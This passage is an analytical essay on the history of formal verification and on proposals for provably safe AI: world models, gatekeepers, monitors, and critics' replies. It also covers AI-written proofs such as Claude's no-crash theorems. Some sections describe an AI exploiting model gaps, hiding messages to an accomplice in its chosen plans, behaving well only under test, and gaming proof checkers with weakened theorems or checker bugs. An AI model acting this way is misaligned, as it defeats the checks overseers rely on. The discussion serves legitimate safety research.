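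The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in principle in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that logic can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only by observing them. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do, even if the proof is short and many people have checked it.

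Fetzer's argument explains the limited adoption poorly, although he is right that a proof cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Hoare had said much the same in 1969, when he made his proofs conditional on the machine obeying his axioms. But engineers in every field calculate with imperfect models, and Maurer had already pointed out that approximate calculations about bridges still increase people's confidence that a bridge will stand. If the gap between a mathematical model and a physical machine had put companies off, chip makers should have been especially reluctant. Woodcock and colleagues found instead that leading hardware developers regularly used model checking and proof.

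### Reliable enough without proof

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) told a conference of formal methods researchers that their warnings had been wrong. Twenty years earlier, it had seemed reasonable to expect that errors would limit the size of programs. By 1996, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths involving computers, which attributed only about ten to software errors.

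Hoare's explanation was that software companies had adopted the habits of other engineers. At each stage of a project, managers required a review in which designers had to persuade experienced colleagues that their decisions were right. This resembles the social process that De Millo and colleagues had found missing from verification, except that the reviewers discussed designs and code instead of formal proofs.

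Testing was harder for Hoare to explain because, as Dijkstra had pointed out, tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Hoare replied that tests are most useful for checking how a team works. When a well-run factory turns out a faulty product, its managers look for the fault in the production line. Similarly, a good software team treats a failed test as a sign that something is wrong with its methods.

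Most programmers fix a bug when it causes trouble and carry on, which Hoare compared to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. Surprisingly, this works for software. Hoare suggested that some bugs cause failures right away, while others hardly ever do. People use even very general programs in the same few ways, so the first kind shows up early.

A rough calculation suggests how many rarely triggered errors remain in a large system. Suppose that each one is likely to appear only once in 5,000 years, and that users still find 100 new ones a year. The system must then contain about 500,000 errors. Fixing every error as it appears would remove only 20% of them in 1,000 years, so after a certain point it is better to leave them alone.

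Companies also built far more protection into their software than it needed. Programmers checked for situations that other code had already ruled out, and real-time systems could restart so quickly that users hardly noticed. Some telephone exchanges ran programs that looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values, which raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Losing an occasional call is acceptable in a telephone exchange, but Hoare observed that air-traffic control cannot use the same technique.

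Hoare credited theory with several improvements in programming practice. It had shown programmers how to organise programs without arbitrary jumps, and a theorem that such jumps are never necessary had helped to persuade IBM's managers to ban them. Type checking, in which a compiler ensures that each variable holds only the kind of value declared for it, also owed much to theory, as did hiding a module's internal data from the rest of the program. Proof rules gave researchers an objective way to compare such ideas, because a feature that makes proofs simpler also tends to make programs easier to understand. Industry had therefore adopted much of the research while doing very little proving. Hoare thought a gap of about twenty years between research and practice was a healthy sign.

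This explanation is the most convincing one for ordinary commercial software, but it has limits. The reliability was expensive, since programmers estimated that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors. Hoare considered this probably the strongest commercial argument for investing more in prevention. The mosquito argument also holds only if users run the software in familiar ways. Attackers look for rare errors and trigger them on purpose, so a bug that would otherwise appear once in 5,000 years may cause damage the week after someone discovers it. Hoare recommended formal proof for a few critical parts of large systems, such as the code that coordinates concurrent processes, where errors can stay hidden for years and then cost millions.

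### Obstacles in daily work

Jones and Thomas, who know many of the British projects at first hand, put more weight on how companies introduced the methods. In their history, companies repeatedly make the mistake of separating the people who write formal specifications from the people who design the system. In the 1960s, IBM's Vienna laboratory wrote a formal description of the programming language PL/I while a separate team designed it. When the Vienna group found a contradiction, it had to explain it to the designers, who changed the English text, sometimes into something equally unclear. IBM repeated the arrangement in the 1970s with a later version of the language and again with a new machine. At Sizewell B, analysts worked on code that another company had already written.

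Companies also needed tools, standards and methods that the researchers had not yet produced. IBM's engineers at Hursley wanted tools for writing and checking Z documents, and they and their managers pushed for an official standard for the notation. The standard came in 2002, nine years after IBM's collaboration with Oxford had ended. Praxis had almost no tools for its set-theory notations and had to combine several formal methods, because none of them covered both what a system does and how its processes interact.

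Hoare similarly complained in 1996 that many practitioners had never studied computing at university and that common tools did not support mathematical symbols. He also blamed researchers for splitting into rival schools, each committed to its own notation. A company seeking advice would have found it hard to know which school to believe.

Some resistance to formal methods came from a fear of raising regulators' expectations. Jones and Thomas describe a meeting at Britain's air-traffic control organisation before it ordered the iFACTS system. Someone objected that if the organisation gave its regulator formal proofs of safety, the regulator might demand such strong evidence every time. Large European companies have also repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods compulsory in the international standard for the most safety-critical software.

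Practical obstacles do not fully explain the limited adoption. Praxis built the core of Tokeneer, its demonstration system for the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 260 person-days, with good tools and experienced staff. The agency found no faults in the software and said that Praxis's team was the most productive it had ever seen, but it ordered no further projects. Tools and training may also have been missing because few companies wanted proof badly enough to pay for them. The backers of Paris line 14, who did want proof, paid for the B tools.

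### What practitioners say

Surveys give some support to Jones and Thomas, although they mostly exclude people who considered formal methods and rejected them. Woodcock and colleagues report that Austin and Parkin, who analysed 126 questionnaire responses in 1993, found no convincing evidence that the methods paid for themselves, and found that many of the other problems come with any change in working habits. Craigen and colleagues studied 12 projects in the same year and found no generally accepted way to estimate the costs.

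In the 2009 survey by Woodcock and colleagues, respondents from about a quarter of the 54 projects mentioned a lack of robust, commercially supported tools. Yet 89% of respondents agreed that their tools had coped with the work, and only 4% disagreed. Experience may have mattered more, since half of the projects had people with considerable experience of the techniques and only about 8% had teams with no such experience.

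The most detailed evidence comes from Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. They interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. These are the points that came up most often, along with some others that bear on the rival explanations:

| Point raised | People, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| How critical the software is helps to decide whether verification is useful | 22 |
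| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automatic tools are too slow | 16 |
| It is hard to communicate with people outside the field | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain when code changes | 12 |
| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Costs have to be weighed against benefits | 10 |

The numbers show how many participants mentioned a subject, not how important they thought it was. Most of the participants were students or researchers, and 17 of the 30 helped develop tools they used. Such people are likely to notice bad tools and less likely to conclude that people can manage without proof. Even so, the most common answer fits Hoare's explanation, since it implies that verification is worth the effort mainly where failure would be serious.

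Nine participants said that verification needs a different way of thinking from ordinary programming, which gives Dijkstra some support as well. De Millo and colleagues were right about maintenance, which still causes trouble even though software now checks the proofs. Brugger and colleagues also compare their results with a 2020 survey by Garavel and colleagues on the state of formal methods, in which 130 experts likewise named lack of expertise, tools that are hard to use, and poor performance as key obstacles.

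### Would cheaper proofs have changed adoption?

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict if the cost of a proof falls:

| Main reason for limited adoption | Would cheaper proofs lead to wider use? |
|---|---|
| Programmers lacked the education or were unwilling to learn | Only if the new tools need much less training. Hostile managers might still refuse. |
| Nobody reads proofs about programs | No, unless people accept a machine's check instead. |
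| The specification may be wrong, or the machine may not match the model | No. The same doubts remain when the proof is free. |
| Ordinary engineering was good enough | Yes, wherever proof becomes cheaper than the testing and failures it would prevent. |
| Tools, training and management got in the way | Partly. Cheaper proofs help with effort and expertise, but not with separated teams or unclear requirements. |

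De Millo and colleagues imagined a working automatic verifier, and objected that a programmer could not learn from its message "VERIFIED" what happens when the program goes beyond its limits. Maurer replied that the precondition states those limits. He is right, but the precondition helps only if whoever wrote the specification knew what the limits should be.

Proofs began to take less work long before AI could write them. In the 1990s the American company Rockwell Collins spent more than 300 hours per instruction verifying part of a microprocessor. On its next processor, the effort per instruction fell almost tenfold for the 54 instructions that the team proved correct, though harder instructions needed new techniques. At about the same time, the developers of Mondex, an electronic cash card, wrote 200 pages of proofs by hand because they expected machine-checked proofs to account for most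 of the project's cost. When researchers returned to Mondex in 2006, they found that mechanising the proofs would have cost only about 10% as much as the original development.

Despite these savings, the share of projects using proof in Woodcock and colleagues' survey fell after the 1990s by as much as the share using refinement, though again perhaps by chance. The share generating tests automatically from specifications rose from 5% to 26%, and the share using model checking grew even faster. Companies were adopting techniques that they could add to their existing process without much human effort. A tenfold saving on a difficult proof may still have left it far too expensive for most of them, so these figures do not rule out a larger effect on adoption if proofs become almost free.

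Even then, the savings for many businesses would have been limited. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Richard Hill, who worked on commercial software in Switzerland, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations. They spent 48% of their staff hours maintaining and improving existing programs, but only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all hours, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Improvements requested by users took about 19% of all hours. A free and perfect proof that every program met its specification would have saved some testing before delivery, but afterwards it could have removed little more than that 8%. Hill could not recall one case in ten years where a proof of correctness would have been useful, and thought programmers needed better ways to avoid writing the wrong specification.

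## The case for AI with formal guarantees and the case against it

Ordinary software became reliable without proof, but that depended on users running into errors and programmers fixing them. A business, for example, can usually repair its payroll program after it goes wrong. People who want formal guarantees for AI are concerned with systems whose first serious failure could be impossible to repair, so the reliability of ordinary software is weak evidence that these systems can do without proof.

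In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed the most ambitious approach, which is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human abilities in most kinds of thinking) that provably meets requirements people have specified. They argued that this would soon be feasible because advanced AI could do the verification and help researchers work out what trained neural networks compute. They also argued that no other path would guarantee safe, controllable AGI.

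A year later the two joined fifteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to describe a broader family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper begins with the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

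Some advocates of formal guarantees compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for calculating with sound models before building anything, but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections and hardly ever use formal verification.

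### From a world model to a guarantee

In guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, using the quantities in that model. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system or its output meets the specification.

Ordinary program verification relates a program's inputs to its outputs. For an AI system that controls equipment or gives medical advice, people care about the output's effects, so the verifier also needs a description of what each output would cause. This description can list everything that might happen next without giving probabilities, as with Dijkstra's overlapping guards, but the verifier must then show that every possibility is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way, because a model that predicted it accurately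 would amount to an AGI.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier gets more computing time. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is hard outside a closed setting.

The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

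| Component | Scale | Low on the scale | Further up | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited (3) | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics (4) |
| Specification | 0–7 | A pool of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
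| Verifier | 0–10 | Ad hoc tests (1) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9) |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 8 is testing with a formula for how much of the range of possible situations the tests leave uncovered.

### An illustrative case: the water tank

This example is invented and far simpler than anything the proposals are meant for. A town has a water tank that holds 100 cubic metres, and an AI system plans the pumping to save on electricity.

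- World model: each hour the pump adds between 0 and 10 cubic metres, as the plan dictates, and the town uses some amount between 2 and 6.
- Specification: the level must never fall below 10, the reserve for fighting fires, or rise above 100.
- Verifier: a small program that checks a plan against every pattern of demand the model allows.

The verifier sits inside a gatekeeper, a verified component that lets a plan take effect only if it comes with a valid safety proof.

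Suppose the level is 50 and electricity gets cheaper in five hours. The AI system first proposes no pumping for eight hours. If the town uses 6 cubic metres every hour, the level after seven hours is 8. No valid proof of this plan can exist, so the gatekeeper blocks it. The AI system then proposes five hours without pumping followed by three hours at full power. As its proof, it supplies the lowest and highest levels possible at the end of each hour:

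| Hour | Water pumped | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 44 | 48 |
| 2 | 0 | 38 | 46 |
| 3 | 0 | 32 | 44 |
| 4 | 0 | 26 | 42 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 10 | 24 | 48 |
| 7 | 10 | 28 | 56 |
| 8 | 10 | 32 | 64 |

The gatekeeper checks each row against the previous row. The lowest level must allow for a demand of 6 and the highest for a demand of 2, and both must stay between 10 and 100. Every row passes, so the pumps follow the plan. The check is valid no matter how the AI system found the plan, and nobody has to understand how the system works.

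So far the guarantee concerns only the model. In the real town, a burst main could push demand above 6. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of doubt. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 per hour, the eight-hour plan is safe with probability at least 99.92%. Over a year of such plans, or 8,760 hours, the bound falls to about 42%. The real risk may be much lower, because many errors in the model would do no harm, but nobody would accept 42% as a guarantee. To get 99% for a year, ε must be no more than about 1 in 870,000, meaning demand leaves its range at most about once a century. No proof can supply that figure, so somebody has to justify it from records of burst mains and fires.

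The formula also assumes that ε limits the risk at every step, whatever has happened before and whatever plan the AI system chooses. That is doubtful if the system searches hard for savings. The model treats each hour as one step, so if the level starts at 10 and the pump adds 6 cubic metres while the town uses 6, the level in the model stays at 10. But if electricity gets cheaper during the hour, the AI system may leave the pump off for the first 24 minutes, while steady demand takes the real level down to 7.6, and then run it at full power for the remaining 36. This mistake is like treating x := x + 1 as atomic on a machine that performs it in three steps, except that here the AI system can save money by exploiting it.

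### What is built correct and what is checked afterwards

The gatekeeper checks each plan after the AI system has produced it, so for the plans this is after-the-fact verification. Engineers could derive the gatekeeper itself by Dijkstra's method. The command for one hour adds the pumped water u to the level and subtracts a demand between 2 and 6. The postcondition is that the level ends between 10 and 100. The weakest precondition is therefore

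16 ≤ level + u ≤ 102,

and the gatekeeper can use it as the guard for each hour's pumping. The AI system is neither correct by construction nor verified. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce it and whether anyone can interpret it.

Other versions are closer to derivation. In the paper's first worked example, an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, with a guarantee that the two programs are equivalent and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security holes. An AI system that constructed the proof along with the translation would do roughly what Dijkstra asked of programmers.

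Tegmark and Omohundro want to go much further. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this proposal as replacing neural networks, or at least their key parts, with ordinary verified software that AI would write or extract from a trained network. The hardware would also come with proofs, because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips. Simple sensors, memory devices and processors would each have a proof that they meet their specification, and engineers would combine them into larger systems whose proofs rest on those of the parts. Suggested early products include AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

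### The limits of models

Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that DNA synthesisers, drones and self-driving cars all exist today, but none comes with a proof that it will do no physical harm. He argues that such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so we should be able to point to several if they were remotely practical.

Dickson's closest example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. The proofs for Paris line 14 had the same limit, since they covered the train-control software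 but not the brakes.

Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and Dickson considers this about the limit of what was possible then. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage. A simulation also needs a measured starting state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that nobody will be able to prove a new DNA sequence harmless any time soon.

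One reader objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make, since guaranteeing that a synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens does not require simulating a body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains both claims. One passage describes machines that refuse particular pathogens, largely by comparing sequences with a list. Engineers can probably build such a machine, but it would not stop an AI system from designing a virus that is not on any list. Dickson's objection is strong against a later example, which asks the machine to reject any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance.

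The specifications in the paper's other examples vary just as widely. The specification for translating code is already nearly formal. An AI system that proposes ways of altering the climate would have to keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy, and most of the work would be expressing that requirement in mathematics.

Dickson also questions whether people could use such proofs if they had them. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to establish that their machine matches the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden alterations. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer running it at all.

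### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that the three-part framework has not solved the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". The framework's supporters must still convince everyone that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

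The water tank example partly supports this. Its proof needs only additions and comparisons, while the difficult questions are whether demand stays below 6 and whether the hourly steps miss anything. But the framework makes those questions explicit. An engineer who reads "between 2 and 6" can check it against last year's meter readings, which is harder to do with an assumption implicit in a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model.

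They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI system's own model might be accurate but impossible for any person to read or audit. The verifier's model also has to be right about every plan it approves, while a dangerous system needs only one plan that works.

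Hatfield-Dodds also complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood settings when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but about powerful general-purpose AI when they discuss why it matters. The complaint is fair wherever a paper relies on power grids for the first argument and on AGI for the second.

Some supporters answer that people could use AI to produce verified tools instead of building general-purpose agents. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would last, because hand-written software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out.

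### Replies to the critics

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's seventeen authors, has replied to both critics. Ammann accepts that a guarantee is only as good as its model, but says the model can be imprecise as long as it is true. The tank model, for example, gives only a range for demand, and the proof is valid for any demand within that range.

For viruses, this means nobody has to predict how ill a patient will become. Ammann suggests checking each protein the virus could make against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. This is much less work than simulating a body. But Ammann acknowledges that the check would reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only infection, and Dickson had pointed out that a dangerous sequence might do harm if someone inserted it directly into human DNA. The check also depends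 on predicting which proteins bind to each other, and those predictions can be wrong.

To deal with errors in the model, Ammann proposes a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor compares the real system with the model and hands control to the backup if the two diverge. For the tank, the backup could pump 6 cubic metres an hour when the level is 50 or below, and nothing when it is higher. This always satisfies the guard, so the backup can take over from any safe level and keep the tank safe. The AI system's plans then need a proof for only about an hour at a time.

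This makes the proofs much easier, but the chance that the model is wrong still accumulates over the year. The backup helps only with errors it can handle. If a burst main drains 20 cubic metres an hour, the pump cannot keep up, whichever controller is running it.

Ammann also considers an AI system that hides messages in its answers. With whole-number pump settings from 0 to 10, there are more than 200 million eight-hour plans. By choosing among them, the system could signal up to 27 bits to an accomplice who can see the pumps, though fewer in practice because not every plan is safe. The remedy is to demand one particular answer, such as the cheapest safe plan with a fixed rule for ties, and a proof that it is the right one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few real tasks have a single answer that anyone can prove is best, so Ammann would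 also accept a limit on how much information the choice of answer can carry.

Ammann concedes that the approach does not provide complete safety. It suits settings that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and Ammann thinks that many such narrow uses could together reduce the danger from AI considerably. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

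Omohundro also agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but answered that both the need for them and the technology were changing. Engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified. He also reported that several experts expected AI by 2026 to prove theorems as well as a mathematician with a doctorate.

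Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life, so formal models of it can have a firm basis. This does little to answer Dickson's objection, because scientists knew the relevant laws when they simulated the single cell, and the simulation was still one of the most advanced ever attempted.

When another reader asked whether he meant to prove that an AGI would behave safely, Omohundro described the narrower aim of making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. Software would have no security holes and hardware would leak no signals, so a specified class of attackers provably could not, for example, steal cryptographic keys. This aim is much closer to what verification has already achieved. However, he also wanted social mechanisms that could withstand manipulation, and specifying those would require describing people.

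### Hardening the software around AI

Some specialists in formal methods have given up on proving anything about the AI system itself and want to verify the software around it, including the software that confines it and the operating systems and networks it might attack. They see proof as one layer of defence among several. Proof can rule out mismatches between the code and its specification, but an attacker may still exploit something the specification leaves out, such as the heat or radio signals a chip gives off.

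The main attraction of verified infrastructure is that its specifications are easier to write. A programmer in the discussion of Dickson's article explained that it is realistic to prove that a program keeps to its intended behaviour whatever an attacker sends it. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server is far harder, because the model would have to include that server and every other one within reach. Verified infrastructure needs the first kind of proof, whereas guaranteeing that an AI agent is harmless on the open internet needs the second.

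*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that people cannot fully monitor AI agents, which may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on, so it helps to secure even just the aspects of those systems that can be defined formally. It also expects AI coding agents to make verification practical for components that used to require too much labour to verify.

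*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one such project, Keystone. A team that includes Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL is building software to run language models for many customers at once, with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Several customers' queries may share one processor, so the software must keep them apart to prevent one customer from seeing another's data. That requirement concerns only the software and hardware, so the team can state it without defining harm or modelling anyone's behaviour. The proofs do not address the quality of the language model's advice, which may still be terrible.

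### ARIA changes direction

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds Keystone. ARIA published the programme's original thesis in early 2024 and began work in the middle of the year. It wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. The programme had three parts, covering mathematical tools, machine learning and applications.

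Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools because general AI had advanced faster than the agency expected. Presumably there was little point in fine-tuning special models when the leading companies' models were improving so quickly. The decision reflects more confidence in AI's ability to help with proofs and is not a sign that formal guarantees had failed.

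The programme also gave up on early international agreement about gatekeepers, which had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. It now begins with cybersecurity, where an earlier American military programme had shown that verified components could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter that carried people. It plans to move on to electricity grids, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools improve. By its second year, the best-known public programme for guaranteed safe AI had therefore shifted mostly to hardening software, at least for its first applications. ARIA's reason for the change was political, so whether gatekeepers would work technically remains an open question.

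The new tools are still ambitious. ARIA wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. It also wants a store of proofs that many AI agents can use at once. An agent could add a theorem to the store only with a proof that the software accepts. When an ordinary proof is infeasible, AI would search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The table of water levels is a very simple certificate.

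Parts of the plan respond to problems the critics raised. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding ways to help people examine them. The plan also lists as an unsolved problem how someone who did not produce a proof can be sure that it describes the system in front of them. Dickson raised this objection about the DNA synthesiser. Ammann had earlier proposed tying proofs to particular machines with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, but people would then have to trust whoever makes the hardware.

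ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of proofs, because a small checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it, but not of a specification drafted by an AI system, because a checker cannot determine whether a subtle omission was intended. The May 2026 plan is more careful and leaves open how much the programme's benefits depend on AI systems being reliable and well aligned.

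### Where the sides part

Advocates and critics agree that a proof is about a model, and both want more verified software. Their disagreement about labour mostly concerns the modelling and specification that come before the proof. Dickson accepted that AI would help prove theorems, but expected it to do little for modelling and specification until it was far beyond human ability, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI to speed up modelling, specification and proof, with people reviewing the results.

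The two sides also disagree about how much a specification has to include. The tank's specification needs only two numbers. Ammann thinks many valuable systems are like the tank, because engineers can list the states a system must never enter without having to define human welfare. The critics reply that the most serious threats involve deception, new weapons or loss of control, and that nobody knows how to write those down as forbidden states.

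A model that covers enough possibilities to be true may rule out too many actions to be useful. Allowing for any demand between 2 and 6 still leaves plenty of safe plans, but a model that allowed for everything a person might do after reading a message would probably rule out every message. The dispute is therefore about how many important systems are predictable enough that a conservative model would still let the AI system do something worthwhile.

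A gatekeeper works only if the AI system's owner installs it and gives the system no other way to act. In 2024 ARIA hoped international agreement would lead owners to do this, but it now relies on cheaper tools and successful demonstrations to persuade people. Hatfield-Dodds expects verified software to lose to machine learning wherever machine learning performs better. If so, the owners of the most capable systems would have the least reason to accept the restriction.

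## Whether AI removes the labour of proof

For more than a decade, seL4 was the usual example of how much work it takes to prove a real program correct. It is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs when. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that in 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That comes to 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of code. According to *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026), the team spent about ten times as long proving the kernel correct as designing and writing it.

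According to the seL4 team's 2009 account, about nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the remaining 11 went into the kernel itself. The team proved an unusually strong result, that the C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel and so never does anything the specification forbids. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code were correct.

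The work needed to change the kernel later varied widely. One new system call, which bundled several existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. It introduced single-use permissions that the kernel creates and deletes while it runs, which broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. De Millo and colleagues had warned in 1979 that a small change to a program could require a large amount of new proof work.

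### Why an unreliable prover can be useful

Language models make mistakes, and one wrong step invalidates a proof. Kleppmann argued that this hardly matters if a proof assistant checks the proof. Someone states the theorem, the model writes a proof, and the proof assistant either accepts it or reports the step that failed. The model then uses the report to try again.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 60 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so failed attempts only use up computing time.

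This works only if the checker is extremely reliable. If a human referee who wrongly accepts one bad proof in 100 checked 10,000 attempts instead, of which 500 were valid, the referee would accept 95 of the 9,500 invalid ones. About 16% of the accepted proofs would then be wrong. The same referee would be adequate for a mathematician who submits three proofs a year.

Langley points out that once the statement is right, the contents of its proof don't matter in theory, so nobody has to read the 20,000-line proof that De Millo and colleagues imagined. In practice, Langley adds, a complicated proof can make a checker use vast amounts of memory, though language models avoided this in a few small tests.

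An AI agent can also get a proof accepted without proving what people wanted, by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient axiom, or exploiting a bug in the checker. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model exploited a flaw in Lean's core. A separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate these proofs. A person writing proofs by hand would rarely find such a flaw, but software that makes millions of attempts, with acceptance as its only goal, is more likely to.

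Errors can also occur in software that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents had written and proved correct. The attack used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

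### No crashes in 123 libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries to find inputs that crash them. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the test's input to the library. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned many of these tests into theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the result as evidence that most real projects no longer need years of expert effort to benefit from proof.

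A fuzz test runs a program on as many inputs as time allows. The corresponding theorem states that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks.

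The theorems are about compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The team compiled each program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq, whose core checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

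Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies to the repaired version, so users benefit only once they have it. The method failed on some targets, since Anthropic is also publishing specifications for which it found no proof.

The property is fairly weak. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would never crash, so it would pass. The setting is also narrow. Each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in, on a model of RISC-V and Linux. OpenNET lists concurrency, libraries loaded at run time and misbehaving hardware among the risks the proofs don't cover.

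Most people run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to do the same for x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, using programs built with the standard Linux library glibc. Before such a program reaches its own first line, it executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as its RISC-V counterpart. The startup code includes a routine that compares two pieces of text, which has 14 instructions and four jumps on RISC-V but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version glibc picks on the team's processor.

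The x86 project began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof about a whole program, from launch to exit. The proof assumes one particular processor, and it does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins. Six weeks is still very fast for building a new model of x86 and completing a first proof in it. The team combined language models with what Leip calls expert human guidance.

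Anthropic's team also proved some stronger properties. One proof shows that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its compression format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that description, the team ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the ordinary one. The results differed for 0.05% of the programs, all on edge cases the team already knew about.

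### Signal's encryption code

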